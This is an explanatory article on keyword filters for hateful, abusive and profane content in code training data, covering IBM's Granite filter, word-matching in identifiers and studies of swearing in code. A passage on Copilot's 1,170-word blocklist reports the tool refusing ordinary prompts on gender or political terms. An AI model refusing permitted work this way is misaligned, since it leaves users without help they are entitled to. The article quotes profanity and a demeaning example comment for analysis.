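# Filtering hateful, abusive and profane content from code training data: keyword thresholds and their effect on model outputs

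## What is hateful, abusive and profane content, and where does it sit in code?

Language models learn to write computer code from large collections of existing programs, often copied from public websites such as GitHub. The comments that programmers left in those files for one another include jokes, complaints, swear words and occasionally slurs. Some model developers remove files with too many swear words or slurs before training. IBM does this for its Granite Code models by counting such words in each file, and calls the material HAP, for hateful, abusive or profane content.

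A well-known case from July 2021 shows how a coding assistant can reproduce such a remark from an old file. GitHub and the AI company OpenAI had just released a preview of Copilot, a plugin for the Visual Studio Code editor that writes code based on the contents of the open file and the position of the cursor (Howard, 2021, *Is GitHub Copilot a blessing, or a curse?*). Armin Ronacher, the creator of the Flask web framework, got it to write out a routine containing the comment "what the fuck?" from the video game Quake III Arena, and posted the result on Twitter. Hanmongkolchai (2025), in *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique*, recounts that Copilot reproduced the routine in full, including the comments.

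The original is in id Software's *q_math.c* (2005), the game's file of mathematical helper functions. The routine approximates 1/√x, which a 3D game constantly needs to scale vectors to length one. It reads the 32 bits of a fractional number as an integer, shifts them one place to the right, and subtracts the result from the constant 0x5f3759df. Reading the difference as a fractional number gives a rough guess y, which one step of Newton's method improves to y(3/2 − xy²/2). Nothing in the file explains where the constant comes from. The swearing is on the line with the constant and expresses bafflement at the arithmetic.

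DeVault notes in *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering* that Ronacher's prompt was deliberately suggestive and included "float Q_", the start of the function's first line. DeVault, who runs a competitor to GitHub, also thinks a user could trigger something similar by accident. Accounts differ on what Copilot did with the licence. Slashdot's *Mixed Reactions to GitHub's AI-Powered Pair Programmer 'Copilot'* reported that it reproduced the original copyright notice. DeVault says the notice was wrong and named the wrong author, and a reader commenting under LWN's *DeVault* (2022) identified it as a BSD licence, which is much more permissive than the GNU General Public License at the head of id Software's file. DeVault's account is more detailed and more likely, which would mean that Copilot reproduced the swear word exactly but replaced the original licence.

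### Why a model repeats what it has read

The first and largest stage of building a code model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol) in a code corpus, a collection of source files that often includes related discussions. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one in two, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty.

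*Granite Code Models* (Mishra, Stallone and colleagues, 2024) describes training IBM's models on 3 to 4 trillion tokens of code in 116 programming languages, then on another 500 billion tokens, a fifth of which were ordinary language. The training loss gave equal weight to next-token prediction and to a variant in which the model restores a missing stretch from the text on either side of it. Both objectives score a swear word the same way as any other token, so the model can lower its loss on one only by predicting it where programmers tend to write it.

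A base model, which has only been pretrained, therefore continues a text by imitating the texts it has seen. Developers usually then train it on examples of requests and good responses to produce an instruction-tuned model, and they may use this stage to discourage offensive replies. Filtering the corpus happens earlier and changes which texts the base model can imitate.

A model can imitate its training data by quoting it, as with the Quake routine, but it rarely quotes at such length. In an internal trial with nearly 300 employees, GitHub searched 453,780 of Copilot's Python suggestions for overlaps of at least 60 words or symbols with the training data. After discarding repeats, standard lists and routine approaches, its researcher counted 41 quotations, about one for every ten weeks that an employee used the tool. All 41 passages appeared in at least ten different training files, and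 35 appeared in more than a hundred. GitHub explains that Copilot saw each file only once in training, so a passage had to recur across many files for the model to memorize it. The Quake routine fits this pattern, since programmers had been sharing it on forums for almost twenty years.

GitHub was examining its own product, which has since changed, but later work on other models also found a low rate of verbatim copying. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the opening of functions from their training data and compared the completions with those of closely matched models without the same exposure. The exposed models alone reproduced between 0.3 and 1.0 per cent of the functions almost word for word. They reproduced another 0.3 to 3.4 per cent as code that behaved the same but was written differently,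 and there is no particular reason to expect the original comment to survive in such a rewrite. Meeus and colleagues selected functions with distinctive logic that an owner might want to protect, so their rates are only a loose guide to how often a model repeats a rude remark.

A model can also imitate the tone of its training data. After training on thousands of exasperated comments, it can write a new one that appears in no file, so a search for copied passages won't find it. A filter on the corpus has to deal with both copying and imitation, and imitation makes it hard to trace an offensive output to a particular document.

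### One label for three things

IBM defines "hateful", "abusive" and "profane" in *Purifying AI*, an explainer by Jonker and Gomstyn about software that scores ordinary sentences for offensiveness. These definitions were not written for source code, so applying them to it takes some interpretation. Mishra and colleagues do not define the words where they describe their filter.

Jonker and Gomstyn define hate speech as expression of hatred toward an individual or group because of an attribute such as race, religion, ethnic origin, disability, gender or sexual orientation. It shows an intent to hurt, humiliate or insult members of the group, or to promote violence or social disorder. A mild example in code would be the comment "this is what happens when women are allowed to program" above a clumsy function. None of the words is rude on its own, but the comment is offensive because it demeans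 women.

Abusive language is rude or hurtful language meant to bully, debase or demean "someone or something". One example is a code comment saying that whoever wrote this parser is an idiot and should find another job. Colleagues can usually look up the person's name, because most projects record who last changed each line. The word "something" widens the definition considerably. Further down in *q_math.c*, the comment "shut up compiler" appears next to a line that sets two variables to zero. The comment is rude and addresses a thing, so a strict reader of the definition would have to ask whether it demeans the compiler.

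Profanity covers toxic words such as expletives, insults and sexually explicit language. "Damn this cache, third time this week" is a very mild example. The definition depends only on the words used, not on whom they address, if anyone. A word list fits profanity better than it fits the other two categories. The categories still overlap, since an insult is profane because of its wording and abusive because of its purpose, and many slurs would fall into all three.

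The categories differ most in the harm they do. IBM's *Toxic output risk for AI*, an entry in the company's catalogue of AI risks, explains the concern by saying that such content can harm the people who interact with a model. This is easy to believe of a slur. A programmer who asks for help with a sorting function and receives a comment that degrades her ethnic group has been hurt, however slightly, because of who she is. An expletive about a bug has no victim because it makes no claim about any reader, though some will find it unprofessional and others will find it funny.

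Counting keywords is a crude but defensible way to filter code, because abuse often includes swearing and a developer with millions of files cannot read each one to find out what the swearing was about. But profanity and abuse are not equally harmful, and a plain word count can rank them the wrong way round. A file with ten curses about a bug scores higher than a file with one slur.

### Where people leave words in a program

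The largest body of ordinary language in source files is in the comments, which the computer skips when it runs the program. Matskevich and Gordon (2022), in *Preprocessing Source Code Comments for Linguistic Models*, extracted comments from 840 of the most popular Python projects on GitHub. They found 2,436,575 comments in 208,661 files and nearly 47 million lines, or about one for every nineteen lines. An older collection of 8,422 projects had almost exactly the same ratio. The great majority of files had fewer than ten comments, while a few had large numbers. About a quarter of the comments in the popular projects (592,063) were docstrings, blocks of text in which a Python programmer describes what a function or module does and which other tools can turn into a manual.

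Matskevich and Gordon observe that compilers and tests hold code to a minimum quality, but nothing checks comments. They found comments written in several human languages, comments written in document-formatting markup, and comments that contained more code. So even comments, the part of a file that looks most like prose, are often not prose, and a dictionary of English swear words covers only some of the prose they do contain.

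Offensive words also occur in the working parts of a program. Every variable, function and class has a name, or identifier, and an annoyed programmer may well choose `stupid_flag` or `crapBuffer`. String literals (text in quotation marks that the program displays or processes) can also contain offensive words, for example in an error message or a line of game dialogue. Test data can contain abuse because a team that writes software to moderate an online forum has to test it on the kind of posts it should catch. The same team may keep a list of banned terms in its code. The program would fail without the offensive words in these lists and tests.

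Hateful, abusive and profane content can also appear in the writing that surrounds code. A commit message is a short note that a programmer attaches to a saved change, and an issue thread is a public discussion where users report faults and debate fixes. People address each other directly in issue threads, so these probably contain more abuse aimed at people and less swearing at hardware. Developers choose whether to train a model on this writing. Mishra and colleagues included GitHub issues in the pretraining data, after removing automatic text, bot comments and non-English discussions, and later used commit messages to train the instruction-tuned versions.

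### Whom the filter is meant to protect

Mishra and colleagues say their filter is meant to reduce the likelihood that the models generate HAP language, but they do not say who should benefit. A developer may want to spare its users, which is the reason given in IBM's risk catalogue and in the explainer by Jonker and Gomstyn, who mention a positive experience for users. It may also want to protect its own reputation. Most companies presumably want both, and both aims lead to the same decision about a slur.

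Sparing users and protecting a company's image call for different filters in other cases. A filter meant to spare users would have to find language that demeans people, including remarks that contain no bad word, like the one about women programmers. It could leave in expletives about arithmetic, such as the comment in *q_math.c*. A company worried about screenshots has reason to remove that comment, along with a good deal of inoffensive material that could look bad beside its logo.

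Copilot offers evidence of the second motive. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that the tool had a list of 1,170 words that stopped it from responding to a prompt or producing an output. The list applied while people used Copilot and was not used to choose training files, but it shows what one developer wanted to keep off the screen. According to NYU's *Banned*, it included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries looked more like an effort to avoid embarrassment than to protect anyone from offensive text, and remarked that no company wants to be the subject of "the next viral thread about AI gone awry". He was an outsider inferring a motive from the list's contents, but a word like "liberal" seems unlikely to harm a reader, which supports his view.

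This kind of caution causes problems for users. In an archived GitHub discussion, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a developer in the fashion industry complained that age and gender are ordinary categories in the data the industry's software handles.

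## Which developers filter code corpora, and by what rule?

IBM gives the clearest description of a word-count filter for code. Other developers use word lists too, but mostly on web pages and often to find pornography.

### How IBM prepared the Granite Code corpus

Mishra and colleagues started from public collections of code and added repositories and issue threads from GitHub. They sorted the files by extension, kept 116 programming languages out of more than 300, and removed files that looked like poor training material. For example, at least a quarter of a file's characters had to be letters, and files in the data formats JSON and YAML had to be between 50 and 5,000 characters long. They also checked each repository's licence and kept only files with permissive licences, which let others reuse the code with few restrictions.

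Next they removed exact duplicates by computing a hash of each file, a fingerprint that changes if a single character does, and deleting files with matching hashes. To find near-copies, they used a looser fingerprint to group files that might be alike, then measured the Jaccard similarity of each pair in a group. This is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the sets of short fragments in the two files. It divides the number of fragments the files share by the number of distinct fragments in either. Where the similarity was 0.7 or higher, they kept only one file.

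They describe the HAP filter after these steps. They made a dictionary of HAP keywords and counted how often those words occurred in each code document, including its comments. They then dropped every document whose count exceeded a threshold, which they based on "a distributional analysis as well as manual inspection of code files".

The filter counts how many times each dictionary word w occurs in document d, written c(w, d), and adds these counts to get a total n(d). It keeps the document only if n(d) ≤ T, where T is the threshold. A file that repeats one expletive ten times therefore gets the same total as a file that uses ten different expletives once each.

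IBM deletes the whole of any document above the threshold, including any useful code in it. For personal data, Mishra and colleagues instead used a trained model to find names, email addresses, passwords and similar details, and replaced each with a placeholder, leaving the rest of the file in place. They could in principle have done the same with offensive comments, and they do not explain why they deleted whole files. One likely reason is that some of the words are in the code itself, where removing them could break the program. If a file is below the HAP threshold and a comment in it calls a named colleague an idiot, the redaction replaces the name but leaves the insult.

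The last step was a scan for malware with ClamAV, an antivirus program.

A copy of the Quake III Arena routine could get through these steps. The licence check should exclude id Software's original, because the GNU General Public License is not permissive. But IBM took the licence from the repository, not the file, so a copy pasted into a permissively licensed project would pass. The search for duplicates might miss it too, because a few borrowed lines do not make two large files 70 per cent alike. Its single swear word is also unlikely to push the HAP count over a threshold meant to keep ordinary files.

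Much of this pipeline comes from StarCoder, an earlier open code model. Mishra and colleagues credit StarCoder's developers for the quality rules and the redaction of personal data but cite no precedent for the HAP count, so it is probably IBM's own addition.

### What IBM leaves out

Mishra and colleagues criticize some open models for "a lack of transparency about the data sources and data processing methods". They describe many parts of their own work precisely, including the similarity cut-off for duplicates, the minimum amount of visible text in a web page's source file and the estimated carbon emissions from training. However, they do not report the HAP filter's dictionary, its threshold or the share of files it removed.

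There seems to be little reason to keep the threshold secret. Programmers cannot reword their files to get past a filter that has already run. A company that would rather not publish a page of slurs under its own name could use a public list and name it, as other developers do.

Mishra and colleagues also give no evidence on whether the filter made the Granite models less likely to produce HAP language. They report no comparison with a model trained on the unfiltered files, and none of the nineteen benchmarks they used measures offensive output. The benchmarks cover tasks such as writing, fixing and translating code, mathematics and calling external tools.

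It is also unclear whether IBM applied its HAP filter to GitHub issues as well as code. Mishra and colleagues say they removed duplicates from both, but they describe the HAP count only for "each code document" and chose the threshold by reading code files. "Code document" could include issue threads, since they were part of the code corpus. This matters because insults in issue threads are more likely to be aimed at a person.

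In the second phase of pretraining, IBM added about 100 billion tokens of prose from sources including the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Mishra and colleagues describe HAP filtering as part of preparing the code and mention no such step for the prose. They call the prose datasets "already preprocessed", so the original publishers may have removed offensive pages. If the publishers did not, the models finished pretraining on data that included unfiltered web text, even though IBM had filtered programmers' comments.

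IBM's published software does not fill these gaps. IBM announces in the models' documentation that it is releasing the framework and pipelines behind the Granite Code data as an open-source toolkit, Data Prep Kit. The modules that Wood, Lublinsky and colleagues (2024) list in *Data-Prep-Kit* handle duplicates, code quality, malware and licence notices, among other things, but none counts offensive words in code. One module deletes documents according to labels attached by earlier modules, so it could carry out the last step of IBM's procedure, but the user would have to supply the dictionary, the counter and the threshold. Wood and colleagues report that the toolkit's exact deduplication removed 16 per cent of a two-terabyte dataset and its near-deduplication removed 24 per cent, but they give no such figure for HAP.

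Two other modules resemble IBM's filter but don't match its description. The one in Data Prep Kit's *Document Quality Transform* checks whether a document contains any word from a public list of obscenities. It records a yes or no instead of a count, and it works only on ordinary text. The other is a HAP module added to the toolkit since Wood and colleagues wrote. Data Prep Kit now lists it for both code and language, but it scores sentences with a trained classifier, according to *Hate, Abuse, and Profanity (HAP) Annotation*. An outsider who wanted to repeat IBM's filter on the same files would have to guess most of the details.

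In addition to cleaning the corpus, IBM warns in its documentation that the Granite Code models were not designed for natural-language tasks. It advises anyone who uses them that way to check all output and consider adding a filter for hateful, abusive and profane (HAP) content.

### Where the word lists come from

Before Granite, developers filtered web pages, not code, for bad words. C4, a corpus of English text from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, has the strictest rule, with T set at zero in the notation above. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that C4's makers dropped any page containing even one entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Data Prep Kit's document-quality module uses the same public list by default.

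C4's makers were trying to collect natural English, not source code. Besides applying the word list, they deleted lines that did not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, lines of fewer than three words, and pages of fewer than five sentences. Most lines of code end in a bracket, a colon or a semicolon, so few programs would have survived these rules, even if they contained no listed words. C4 is therefore a poor model for a code filter, but it is a good example of disclosure because the list is public and the threshold is obvious. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* also provides a version of the corpus made without the word list, so anyone can check what the list removed.

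For Llama 3, Meta first removed websites that it had ranked as harmful or that were known for adult content. It then counted "dirty words", as it explains in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), to catch adult websites missing from its lists of blocked domains. Meta cites C4's makers for the method but does not say how many of these words a page must contain to be removed.

About 17 per cent of Llama 3's pretraining data was code, or roughly 2.7 trillion of 15.6 trillion tokens, a little less than IBM used for Granite. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta describes classifiers that find web pages containing code and tools that preserve its layout, but its account of the pretraining data mentions no keyword rule for code. Nor did Meta report one for the original LLaMA, whose training data included GitHub code under three permissive licences. *Dolma* (2024), which describes another large corpus,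 reviews the original LLaMA's data and lists a toxicity test of the model but no toxicity filter on the data.

OpenAI says in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it used a word list and classifiers to identify documents with a high likelihood of containing inappropriate erotic content, and then removed them. It does not publish the list or explain how it weighed the words against the classifiers' scores. It says it filtered its "dataset mix", which sounds like the whole collection, so the list may have been applied to source code as well, though the filter was meant to find erotic content rather than racial abuse.

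A year later, OpenAI was filtering a wider range of content. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists hateful content and violence among the material OpenAI removed before training, using its Moderation API, which classifies harmful text, and other safety classifiers. The card mentions no word list. OpenAI says that filtering cannot deal with harms that depend on nuance and context, and that most of its effective safety work happens after pretraining.

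That is a reasonable position for a company whose users only see the finished product. But IBM also lets people download Granite's base models, and the contents of the corpus matter more for those users because no later training corrects what the model learned from it.

### Why code needs a different rule

Some developers don't apply word lists to page text. The Falcon team identified adult pages only by their web addresses, according to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023). It banned 4.6 million domains outright and scored other addresses by the suspicious words in them. The team ignored the page text because, it said, word lists like C4's also remove legal and medical material, and classifiers can remove too much writing by minorities.

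Domain lists work on the web because pornography tends to have its own websites, and a developer can exclude a whole site without reading it. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) treats these lists as an efficient first safeguard and keyword matching as a refinement, but warns that both can discard a lot of data. Code lacks this first safeguard because much of it comes from a single domain, GitHub, where a file full of abuse may sit in the same folder as twenty harmless ones. Repository names might reveal a few obvious cases, but otherwise a developer has to look inside the files.

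Filtering by content is harder for code than for web pages because the offensive text is a smaller part of the document. An adult web page repeats explicit words many times, so a developer can set a high threshold and still catch it. In code, an abusive comment may be one line in a file of a thousand. Word counts borrowed from web filtering are good at finding documents that are offensive throughout, but few source files are.

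The closest published parallel to IBM's rule applies to web pages, which contain both code and ordinary text. *WebCode2M* (2024) presents a dataset that pairs images of web pages with the code that produces them, for training models that turn a design into a working page. The paper counted bad words in each page's text, using two public lists, and removed pages with more than 20. One of the lists covers several languages, which is useful because about half of the text was not in English. The paper also used an image classifier to remove explicit screenshots.

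*WebCode2M* gives the same reason for a generous limit, that a normal page may contain a few inappropriate words while an adult site contains far more. It set the limit after experiments with the first portion of its data. A page with three swear words would fail C4's test but easily pass WebCode2M's. People outside IBM can't tell whether a source file with three swear words would be kept in the Granite corpus.

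| Developer or corpus | Rule | Unit judged | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite Code | More dictionary hits than a threshold | Code document | The steps, but not the words, the threshold or the share removed |
| WebCode2M | More than 20 hits from two lists | Web page paired with its code | Both lists and the threshold |
| C4 | One hit from one list | Web page | The list, the rule and a version without the word filter |
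| Meta, Llama 3 | "Dirty word" count, after blocking domains | Web page or site | The purpose, but not the number |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Word list and classifiers, for erotic content | Document | The purpose, but not the words or the cut-off |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | Moderation API and safety classifiers | Not stated | The types of content removed |
| Falcon, RefinedWeb | Blocked domains and words in the address | Web address | The method and the number of blocked domains |

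The table shows only what developers report, and some may filter code without mentioning it. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 papers and technical reports on general-purpose English language models and their data. They found that some earlier teams released their filters and data for others to examine, but developers now tend to keep both the scripts and the results private, with a few exceptions such as Dolma.

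The survey is less reliable on individual companies. Stranisci and Hardmeier list GPT-4 among the models whose reports mention no filtering of harmful content, although OpenAI describes its filter for erotic text. They also write that Meta detected toxic content for Llama 3 without removing it, which seems inconsistent with Meta's account of filtering out adult websites. But they are right that many descriptions have become very vague. Their example is Google's report on its Gemma models, which mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". IBM gives much more detail, describing a dictionary, a count and a threshold, though it leaves out the numbers.

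## How are the words found in source code, and what kind of code contains them?

IBM also does not say how its filter recognised a word. This matters more in code than in ordinary prose, where spaces and punctuation separate the words. Programmers run words together, abbreviate them and attach numbers to them, so the same file can produce no hits or several hundred, depending on the search method.

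### Three ways to match a word

A substring search looks for the letters of a dictionary word anywhere in the text. It finds "ass" in `assert` and `class`, "hell" in `shell`, "tit" in `title`, "crap" in `scrape`, and "cum" in `cumsum`, a common name for a running-total function. Almost every Java file declares a class, so a substring search with C4's limit of zero would delete nearly all the Java in a corpus. A higher limit would still count against well-tested code, because a test file can easily contain a hundred `assert` statements.

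Searching only for whole words avoids matching `ass` in `class`, but it misses words joined to others in identifiers. Regular expressions, the standard notation for search patterns, mark a word boundary with `\b`, as in `\bass\b`. A boundary is a place where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character, or the start or end of the text. Most programming languages forbid spaces in identifiers, so programmers join words with underscores (snake_case) or capitals (camelCase). Neither creates a boundary between the words, so a whole-word search for `damn` or `crap` finds nothing in `damn_cache` or `crapBuffer`.

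That is a large blind spot, since *Modeling Vocabulary for Big Code Machine Learning* (2019) reports that identifiers make up about 70 per cent of source code. The paper also notes that programmers nearly always mark the joins between words in one of these two styles, so a program can split them apart.

*Splitting source code identifiers using Bidirectional LSTM Recurrent Neural Network* (Markovtsev, Long and colleagues, 2018) includes a short program that splits identifiers into words. In outline, it cuts the text at every character that is not a letter, including underscores and digits. It also cuts between a lowercase letter and a capital that follows it, so `crapBuffer` becomes "crap" and "buffer". When a short run of capitals is followed by lowercase letters, it cuts before the last capital, so `XMLParser` becomes "xml" and "parser". A filter can then look up each piece in its dictionary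 and count only exact matches.

The table shows what the three methods match using a small dictionary: ass, crap, cum, damn, hell, shit and tit. All three ignore case, and a dash means no match.

| Text in the file | Substring | Whole word | Split identifier | Is it a swearword? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `assert` | ass | – | – | No |
| `shell` | hell | – | – | No |
| `cumsum` | cum | – | – | No |
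| `cum_sum` | cum | – | cum | No |
| `ASSOCSTR_SHELLEXTENSION` | ass, hell | – | – | No |
| `bossHitPoints` | shit | – | – | No |
| `damn cache` (in a comment) | damn | damn | damn | Yes |
| `damn_cache` | damn | – | damn | Yes |
| `crapBuffer` | crap | – | crap | Yes |
| `crap2` | crap | – | crap | Yes |
| `crapbuffer` | crap | – | – | Yes |

Splitting gets two of these wrong. It turns the harmless `cum_sum` into a hit by isolating an abbreviation of "cumulative", and it misses `crapbuffer`, which has no capital or underscore to mark the join. The second kind of error is fairly common. Markovtsev and colleagues collected 49.2 million distinct identifiers from 182,014 popular GitHub projects and estimated that naming style doesn't help with up to 7.5 per cent of them. Of the rest, 15 per cent still contained joined words after splitting. Together, these two groups make up as much as about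 a fifth of distinct identifiers, though they may be rarer in actual files than well-formed ones.

More elaborate splitters try to find unmarked boundaries between words. Markovtsev and colleagues trained a neural network on identifiers with their capitals and underscores removed. About 95 per cent of the splits it proposed were correct, and it found about 96 per cent of the real ones. *Can Identifier Splitting Improve Open-Vocabulary Language Model of Code?* (2022) describes Ronin, which combines rules with a table of frequent word parts. Either splitter might separate `crapbuffer` correctly, but it might also split `bosshitpoints` in the wrong place and produce a swearword that the programmer didn't write.

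Software engineers also use these tools for other jobs. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026), which looks for words associated with unreliable tests, chose Ronin because the test code mixed several naming styles. The study kept each original identifier alongside its pieces. A swearword filter could usefully do the same, because splitting `dumbAss` would prevent a match with "dumbass". The filter would then have to avoid counting the same insult twice.

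### Matches by chance

Some text in source files is not made of words. Programmers often embed images, fonts and security certificates in code using base64, which encodes binary data with 64 characters (uppercase and lowercase letters, the ten digits, + and /). A 100-kilobyte image becomes about 133,000 characters of apparent gibberish.

If those characters are effectively random, a substring search that ignores case has a 2 in 64 chance of matching any one letter, so it matches a particular three-letter word at a given position with probability (2/64)³, or one in 32,768. It would find "ass" and "tit" about four times each in the image. Longer words match by chance much less often, and a particular four-letter word would turn up about once in eight such images.

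A whole-word search almost never matches a word by chance in base64 data, because it also needs a + or a / on each side of the word. The chance of a match at any position is (1/32)⁵ for a given three-letter word, or about one match in 250 images. Splitting, the best of the three methods for identifiers, produces about a hundred times as many matches, or one in every two images, because random changes of case break the text into short pieces. A developer could avoid most of the problem by skipping very long unbroken strings before searching. IBM's rule that letters must make up at least a quarter of a file would not help, since about four-fifths of base64 characters are letters.

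Minified files cause a similar problem. To make a web page load faster, developers run its JavaScript through a program that removes spaces and comments and replaces meaningful names with the shortest ones available. Such programs typically work through the alphabet, starting with `a` and `b` and eventually reaching `aa` and `ab`. After a few thousand names, they start on three-letter ones, some of which are rude. Because these are complete identifiers, even a whole-word search will count every use.

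A related measurement suggests that patterns designed for prose can fail badly on code. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) searched ten training corpora for phone numbers and checked up to 100 matches in each by hand. In C4, 92 per cent were genuine, compared with only 9 per cent in The Stack, a public collection of about 545 million source files. One false match was part of a longer reference number in a note about a software fix. For email addresses, 99 per cent of the matches in C4 were genuine and 53 per cent in The Stack, where one false match was the name and version of a software package. The 9 per cent figure does not carry over to swearwords, because digits are unusually common in code. But a developer who borrows a word filter designed for web pages should still check its matches by hand before deleting anything.

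### How one study counted swearwords in C

The most detailed public account of swearword matching in code is a bachelor's thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In *Is there a Correlation between the Use of Swearwords and Code Quality*, Strehmel (2023) asked whether C projects containing swearwords had lower-quality code. He took more than 300 English swearwords from a public online dictionary, used GitHub's code search to find C files containing each one, and downloaded their repositories. He then searched every repository again with his own patterns and discarded those in which he could not confirm a swearword.

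Strehmel preferred to undercount swearwords rather than count harmless text by mistake. He distinguished three cases according to how the programmer had capitalised the word:

- A swearword in small letters counts if it stands alone or if a separator comes before it, as in `what_the_fuck`. A capital letter may follow it, as in `fuckThis`.
- A swearword with only its first letter capitalised also counts in the middle of a camelCase name, as in `whatTheFuck`.
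- A swearword entirely in capitals counts alone or between separators, as in `WHAT_THE_FUCK`.

The separators are hyphens, underscores and digits. Strehmel considered allowing characters such as * and +, but thought a stricter set made it safer to assume the programmer meant to swear. His examples are a better guide to the rules than the patterns printed in the thesis, one of which has an unmatched bracket.

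His test case is a variable for the remaining health of a powerful enemy in a video game. The name `bosshitpoints` contains "shit" but does not count, because nothing separates the word from the letters around it. `bosShitPoints` does count, because he assumes the programmer capitalized the "S" on purpose. This seems right, although the capital could also be a typo.

The patterns miss `zeroFucksGiven` and `this_fucking_sucks` because an ending directly follows the dictionary word. They also miss any swearword outside the dictionary, and they don't account for context. Adding common endings to the dictionary would fix many of the misses, but it would also lengthen the list and create some new accidental matches.

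Counting the swearwords was also slow with Python's standard regular expression library, which took 579 seconds on a benchmark of two repositories. Google's re2 library took 8 seconds. The standard library tries one way of fitting a pattern to the text and backtracks when it fails, which is slow when a pattern allows an arbitrary run of characters before the swearword. The re2 library first converts the pattern into a deterministic finite automaton, a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and next character. It can then read the text in a single pass.

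Strehmel had to search for each swearword separately because a single pattern covering the whole dictionary was too large for re2 to compile. Splitting identifiers is probably better for a corpus of hundreds of millions of files, because the program reads each file only once and looks up each piece in a hash table. Each lookup takes about the same time whether the dictionary has thirty words or three thousand.

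### Do swearwords mark bad code?

If files with swearwords contained worse code, removing them would improve the training data even if it had no effect on offensive output. Strehmel expected no difference in code quality between repositories with swearwords and others. He scored both groups with SoftWipe, a tool that combines the results of several automatic code checkers into a mark from 0 to 10 for adherence to coding standards. About 3,800 repositories with swearwords averaged 5.87, and about 7,600 in a comparison group averaged 5.41. The 99 per cent confidence intervals, 5.81 to 5.93 and 5.38 to 5.45, do not overlap.

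In the abstract of his thesis, Strehmel writes with some humour that the question has troubled mankind throughout the Anthropocene, and suggests that swearing reveals a programmer's deep emotional involvement with the code. He also mentions stress relief as a possible explanation, but is clear that a correlation does not mean swearing improves anyone's work. The gap of 0.46 points is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance, but what it measures is less certain because the two groups differed in other ways.

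Strehmel drew the comparison group from repositories with at least four stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again, but he set no minimum for the repositories with swearwords. He hoped the star rule would exclude obscure projects and raise the quality of the comparison group. If the rule did raise quality, treating both groups the same way would show a larger gap, but he did not test whether stars and SoftWipe scores are correlated.

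The comparison group could also contain swearwords. The abstract describes it as code without them, but according to the body of the thesis, Strehmel did not exclude them. Swearwords in the comparison group would tend to hide a real difference, so they cannot easily explain the one he found.

A more serious concern is that selecting repositories that contain a swearword favours large ones, which may have more maintainers and stricter reviews. If each line has a small, independent chance p of containing a swearword, a repository of n lines contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in 20,000, that is about 5 per cent for 1,000 lines and over 99 per cent for 100,000. Strehmel excluded repositories above 625 megabytes and plotted scores against lines of code, but he did not adjust the averages for size. He also found an unexplained cluster of swearing repositories with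 scores near 8. Allowing no more than two repositories per author did not remove the cluster, though that limit would not have excluded copies of one project uploaded by different people.

A program can also follow coding standards and still give wrong answers, while the routine from Quake III Arena worked very well despite its baffling constant and the comment beside it. Strehmel left compiler warnings out of the score, although SoftWipe can check them, because they were hard to collect automatically.

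A smaller study, however, linked toxic language to worse code. In *Exploring the Impact of Toxic Comments in Code Quality*, Sayago-Heredia, Chango and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to score the toxicity of commit messages and applied it to successive releases of one project. Toxicity correlated with the density of duplicated lines (0.69), with "code smells", or signs of poor design (0.51), and more weakly with bugs (0.28). But the number of toxic comments increased with each release, and many problems accumulate as a project grows, so time could account for much of the pattern. The study also measured hostility in commit messages, not swearwords in files. Neither this study nor Strehmel's, which is much larger, gives developers good reason to treat a swearword as a sign of bad code. On this evidence, a filter that deletes whole files for swearing also deletes code of about ordinary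 quality.

### How common the words are

The best figures for a code corpus come from Elazar and colleagues, who searched The Stack with a published word list and found toxic language in 1.85 per cent of documents, or roughly ten million files. A classifier trained on text from Wikipedia and Twitter flagged 1.16 per cent. The word list flags a document for a single match and the classifier for a single toxic sentence, so a filter that allows a few hits per document would remove fewer documents.

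These rates are low compared with those for the web. In OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the word list flagged 13.8 per cent of documents and the classifier flagged 16.5 per cent. The word list flagged even more of the academic papers in a corpus called peS2o, at 17 per cent, which was higher than its rate for any of the web collections. Its figures therefore measure vocabulary rather than hostility.

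| Corpus | Kind of text | Flagged by word list | Flagged by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | Source code | 1.85% | 1.16% |
| C4 | Web pages, already filtered by word list | 0.01% | 5.75% |
| OpenWebText | Web pages | 13.8% | 16.47% |
| peS2o | Academic papers | 17.0% | 9.56% |

In The Stack, Elazar and colleagues also counted 84.8 million offensive words that did not refer to minorities, about one in every 18,000 tokens, and 4.6 million possibly offensive references to minorities. The first group was about eighteen times as large as the second. If the 1.85 per cent of files flagged were flagged only for these two groups of words, as seems likely from the figures for C4, they contained nine such words each on average, and a few files probably contained far more.

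The true rate for code could be higher or lower. Elazar and colleagues do not explain whether their word search looked inside identifiers, and a classifier trained on tweets is poorly suited to C programs. They excluded The Stack from a separate analysis of the sentiment around words for gender, race and religion because those words mostly appeared outside natural language.

The discussions around code have been easier to study. In *The Landscape of Toxicity*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025) ran a detector built for software engineers' language over 101.5 million comments on pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. The detector flagged 0.74 per cent of the comments, and the researchers read 600 of these and agreed that 532 were toxic. Of those 532, 58 per cent contained profanity, 17 per cent insulted someone, and 3 per cent attacked a person's identity. A word list should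 therefore find more than half of the toxic comments, but mostly the milder ones.

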